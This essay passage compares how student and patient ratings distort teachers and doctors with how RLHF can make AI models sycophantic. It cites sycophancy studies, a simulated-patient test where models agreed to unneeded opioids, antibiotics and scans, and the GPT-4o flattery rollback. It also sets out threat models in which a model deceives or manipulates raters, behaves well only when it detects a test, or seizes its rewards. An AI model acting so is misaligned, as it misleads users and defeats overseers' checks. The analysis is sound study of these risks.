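For antibiotics, an employer or government can measure prescribing directly and use the result to counter the pressure from patients' ratings. *Provision of Social Norm Feedback to High Prescribers of Antibiotics in General Practice* (Hallsworth, Chadborn and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial in England with 1,581 general practices that were among the heaviest prescribers in their areas. The country's chief medical officer sent doctors at a random half of them a letter saying that 80 percent of local practices prescribed fewer antibiotics. Over the next six months, antibiotic prescribing at the practices that got the letter was 3.3 percent lower than at the others. The effect was small, but sending a letter costs almost nothing.

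More frequent and more specific feedback seems to work better. Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, studied 248 clinicians in Boston and Los Angeles. Some got monthly emails telling them whether they were "top performers", meaning those who wrote the fewest needless prescriptions. The rate at which they prescribed antibiotics for infections that don't call for them fell from 19.9 to 3.7 percent. It also fell from 24.1 to 13.1 percent in the comparison group, so the emails probably account for only about 5 percentage points of the drop. Making clinicians type a justification into the patient's record worked about as well, lowering the rate by 7 points relative to the comparison group.

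Not every trial of peer comparison has succeeded, as the smaller one described earlier shows. But doctors who prescribe less don't seem to lose much approval, since ratings barely fell in the large urgent care network.

Universities could send teachers a similar letter about how their students did in the next course. It would be less convincing because a value-added estimate based on one or two classes is mostly noise, whereas needless prescriptions are easy to count.

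## What do these cases suggest about AI trained on human approval?

These cases suggest that training an AI model on approval will teach it whatever its raters predictably reward, including agreement with their mistakes. They are a poor guide to how strong this effect will be. In a recent test with simulated patients, one model agreed to unneeded treatment in every conversation, while two others never did. There is also good evidence that much of the tendency to agree appears before training on ratings begins.

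### How training on ratings works

Developers first train a model to predict text, and then to imitate examples of good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. Finally, they adjust the first model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model, usually with a penalty for changing too much from how it answered before.

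| | University | Hospital or clinic | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater | Student | Patient | Hired rater or user |
| Rated party | Teacher | Doctor | AI model |
| Score | Teaching score | Patient satisfaction score | Reward model's prediction of what people prefer |
| True aim | Learning | Health | Accurate and useful answers |

RLHF trains a model on a reward model's predictions of what people would choose, and those predictions can add errors of their own. The human cases have no real counterpart to this, because teachers see what their students wrote.

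The best-studied rater bias in AI leads to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse.

### The worry and the reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* that human raters "make systematic errors – regular, compactly describable, predictable errors." The best prediction of their ratings therefore includes those errors. He thinks an AI that perfectly learned and maximized the ratings would kill the raters, because deceiving or replacing them is another way to get high scores.

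In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra makes a related argument about a hypothetical, very capable model. She argues that training on human feedback would push the model to "make its behavior look as desirable as possible", even when honesty would look worse. The model would be like an English major who knows how a professor's politics affect the grading. More careful raters wouldn't solve the problem, because the model would then have a reason to manipulate those raters instead.

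Cotra concedes that students, employees and advertisers do this all the time without endangering humanity. The danger would come later, if a model became powerful enough that seizing control of its own rewards worked better than pleasing people. We can't learn much about that from teachers and doctors, because they have no way to take over the institutions that evaluate them.

The usual reply is that modest errors in the ratings should cause only modest harm. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online dialogue about Yudkowsky's point, one participant asks why a slightly wrong reward model would be catastrophic, when it seems we would lose value only where it is wrong. Machine learning can also cope with a lot of bad data. A program can learn to recognize handwritten digits even when random wrong labels far outnumber the correct ones.

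But rater bias doesn't cancel out the way random errors mostly do. The other participant in the dialogue adds that an approximation is safe to maximize only if it is roughly right everywhere. People's ratings may be nearly right in familiar situations and very wrong in strange ones, and an AI searching hard for high scores will find those.

These cases mostly support the reply, at least under ordinary pressure. Ratings often failed to reflect what students would need in later courses, but the harm to any one student was small. Teachers and doctors also tried only a few obvious ways to raise their scores, such as easier grades and extra prescriptions. An AI that could search far more widely might find much worse ones, and these cases provide no evidence about whether it would.

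### Simulated patients who won't accept a refusal

The closest parallel to the medical studies comes from Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SycoEval-EM*. They had 19 models play an emergency doctor in text conversations, while another AI played a patient who wanted one of three things that guidelines advise against:

- An opioid for back pain that began three days earlier, after the patient lifted something.
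- An antibiotic for a sinus infection that was probably viral.
- A CT scan for a migraine-like headache without any warning signs.

The researchers gave each model the relevant guideline and told it to be empathetic. They also told it that patient satisfaction was important but had to be balanced with sound medical advice. The patient kept pressing for ten exchanges, using one of five tactics, such as expressing fear, citing a study or mentioning another doctor who always agreed. Each model had 75 conversations, 1,425 in total.

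Three AI judges decided by majority vote whether the model had agreed to the request. Two physicians checked 95 of the conversations and almost always reached the same verdict.

Overall, the models gave in 36 percent of the time, but the rate varied greatly from model to model. The table shows the percentage of conversations in which some of the models agreed to each request.

| Model | Opioid | Antibiotic | CT scan |
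|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12 | 60 | 68 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-3 Mini | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 19 models | 27 | 38 | 44 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, from Anthropic, and Grok-3 Mini, from xAI, were the only two models that never gave in. Newer models didn't reliably give in less often. GPT-5 Mini gave in 47 percent of the time, while the older GPT-4.1 Nano gave in only 9 percent of the time. The tactics were about equally effective, with success rates between 35 and 39 percent.

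As a group, the models were most careful with opioids, even though nobody could sue them over an overdose. Peng and colleagues suspect that the models' training text describes the dangers of opioids more vividly than those of unnecessary scans. If so, doctors may also be cautious about opioids partly because they know the danger, not only because they fear blame.

The study can't show that models yield more than doctors do, since no doctors went through the same conversations. Few real patients would keep asking through ten refusals. Because the patient asked for a treatment in every conversation, the study also can't rule out that some models would have offered it anyway. In the sciatica experiment, more than half of the doctors would have prescribed a narcotic without being asked. The models date from October 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

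Models yield much less often when a user presses them only once. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, ran 1.2 million trials in which a user made a false medical claim to one of five models with downloadable weights. The models abandoned a correct answer 7.0 percent of the time when the user challenged it, and endorsed the false claim 2.5 percent of the time when it was in the first message.

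Ping and colleagues also found that the odds of a model abandoning its answer were 2.6 times as high when the user claimed to be a physician as when the user was a layperson. These trials were about facts rather than prescriptions, which may be another reason the rates were so much lower than in the emergency conversations.

### Does training on ratings cause sycophancy?

Early studies made RLHF seem the most likely cause of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in five AI assistants, and showed that people and reward models sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one. Wen and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF could make a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers were right, without making it better at the task. Similarly, the fluent lectures made students more confident without teaching them more.

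Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how the training could turn a bias in the ratings into sycophancy. Suppose a user has a false belief, and the model can either agree or correct it. If all agreeing answers get one reward and all correcting answers another, their result simplifies to

$$\text{new odds of agreeing} = \text{old odds of agreeing} \times e^{\beta \times \text{reward gap}}$$

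The reward gap is how much higher the reward model scores agreeing than correcting, and *β* is how hard the training pushes toward high rewards. For example, a model that agrees 20 percent of the time has 1-to-4 odds of agreeing. If agreeing scores one point higher than correcting, the rate rises to about 40 percent with a *β* of 1 and about 83 percent with a *β* of 3. If correcting scores one point higher, the rate falls to about 8 percent with a *β* of 1 and about 1 percent with a *β* of 3.

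So a small bias can have a large effect if training optimizes strongly enough for ratings, but the same training makes a model more truthful when corrections get higher ratings. Training also has little sycophancy to amplify if the model almost never agrees with a particular false belief.

Shapira and colleagues had several real reward models score answers to questions in which the user suggested something incorrect. For each question, they compared 64 answers that agreed with the user with 64 that corrected the user. The answers that agreed had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. When the researchers generated more answers to those questions and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy increased. On the other questions, the same procedure reduced sycophancy.

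Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, asked when sycophancy appears. They tested three small models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. The table shows sycophancy scores, in percent, just before and just after preference training.

| Test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
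| Sides with the user's opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Human approval can't be the only cause of the sycophancy. Most of it was present before preference training, which increased it in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest late increase on any test was 11.7 points, when OLMo 3 went through a further stage of training that rewarded answers a computer could check.

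These results don't rule out that human raters are partly to blame. The three models have at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models probably have. Their developers also trained them directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without the separate reward model that RLHF uses. And larger models that had already gone through preference training wrote many of the fine-tuning examples. A new lecturer can similarly pick up lenient grading by copying colleagues who learned to please students.

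The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Shapira and colleagues predict that training on ratings will increase sycophancy on some questions and reduce it on others. That could easily produce the small, inconsistent changes Yang and colleagues found. Training on ratings can add to sycophancy, but it wasn't the main source, at least in these small models.

### How much do human raters prefer agreement?

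These cases suggest less about AI trained on human approval than the early studies might imply. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human choices between answers. For each collection, it subtracted how often people chose the less agreeable answer from how often they chose the more agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment. In all three, the two answers were most often equally agreeable.

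Much of this preference was also fair, because the user was right. Cases where users made a mistaken claim about morality or relationships are more worrying. In those cases, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the model they prefer. In Community Alignment, which was designed to collect diverse values, it was −2.3 points, so raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Rater bias seems to depend a lot on who the raters are and what they think they are judging.

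Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that people favor agreement more when they rate answers to their own questions, because they may share the mistake in the question. If so, students and patients should be more biased toward agreement than hired raters who judge answers to strangers' questions, because students and patients always rate teaching or care they received themselves.

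A developer could also correct the bias by subtracting points whenever a model agrees with a false belief. This penalty is more precise than the University of Washington's adjustment for grades, which lowers scores for good teachers along with lenient ones. But the developer needs a reliable way to detect such agreement, and a model trained against an unreliable detector may learn to exploit its mistakes.

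### The GPT-4o rollback

In the best-known real case, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

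OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. As quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said its changes had weakened its main reward signal. It also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, noted that OpenAI hadn't used such a reward before and thought including any thumbs-up data was risky.

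Telemedicine patients give a doctor a star rating before they know whether the prescribed antibiotic helped. A ChatGPT user can likewise give a thumbs-up to encouraging advice long before finding out whether it was good.

According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI also had a warning from some testers, who thought the model seemed slightly "off", but the company released it because users had liked it in trials. A university would make the same mistake if it ignored a colleague's doubts about a lecturer because the teaching scores were good.

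The episode is limited evidence about causes. OpenAI was explaining its own failure, and without a controlled comparison, its account can't establish how much of the change came from the thumbs data.

### Where the comparison holds

The closest human counterpart to RLHF is the lecturer who keeps whatever changes happened to raise the scores and gradually makes the course easier without meaning to, rather than the one who cynically hands out As. RLHF similarly strengthens whatever behavior scored well, and a model doesn't need to plan anything for this to happen. A college that renews the contracts of its highest-rated lecturers gets a similar result even if none of them changes how they teach.

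Students, patients and chatbot users can all judge clarity and politeness, but they usually have to give their rating before they can see the results.

### Where it breaks down

The effect of approval on people is a minimum estimate of its effect on AI models if we expect models to be at least as susceptible to it, and a maximum estimate if we expect them to be no more susceptible.

These cases give a lower bound on how much models respond to ratings, because models get far more feedback than professionals do. A lecturer gets one set of scores per course and may need years to learn what raises them, while a model can learn from thousands of judgments in a single training run. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using AI judges, telling some to reward qualities such as supportiveness and others to reward the opposite. Training with the first group produced more inappropriate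 agreement, and the difference grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps to 3.0 after 1,000. More training should also make a model follow its raters more closely when they reward honesty, so a stronger response to ratings does not necessarily mean more harm.

Knowledge of the raters also suggests that approval will distort AI at least as much as it distorts professionals, though only for biases that raters really have. Many Harvard teachers seem to have been wrong about how workload affects their scores. A reward model learns from people's actual choices, so it should make fewer mistakes of that kind. Models can also adapt to each person in a way that a lecturer with 150 students can't. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increase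 ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference.

AI trained on human approval could behave better or worse than these professionals, because people form norms before anyone scores them. Doctors spend years learning what good care is before patients rate them, and a bad rating doesn't make them forget it. A model's earlier training can also give it standards, but it often makes the model sycophantic too, and later training on ratings can overwrite what it learned earlier. On the other hand, two models refused every request in 75 conversations with a very stubborn patient, and few doctors would be that consistent. How a model behaves depends mostly on what developers teach it before and alongside the ratings.

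Career risk could make a model either more or less likely than a professional to give in. Peng and colleagues point out that doctors face professional and legal consequences that models don't, which may make it easier for a model to give in. But fear of losing a job is also one of the main reasons untenured teachers grade leniently. A model has no job to lose, and RLHF changes its behavior directly rather than through fear. The company faces the pressure instead, because it may lose customers if they find a rival's model more agreeable.

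The best reason to hope that approval will distort AI no more than it has distorted teachers and doctors is that models are easier to test. To learn how ratings affect teachers, researchers had to wait for a grade cap or for students to be randomly assigned. With a model, they can repeat the same conversation with one sentence changed, or compare versions from before and after each stage of training. A company can also withdraw a bad update within days, while a department that has become lenient may stay that way for decades.

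Tests limit the harm only if developers test for the right thing and act on what they find. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had asked its testers to concentrate on tone and style and had not explicitly told them to look for sycophancy. Cotra also expects that a sufficiently capable model would learn to recognize when it might be in a test. If it then behaved well only in tests, the tests would no longer limit the harm.
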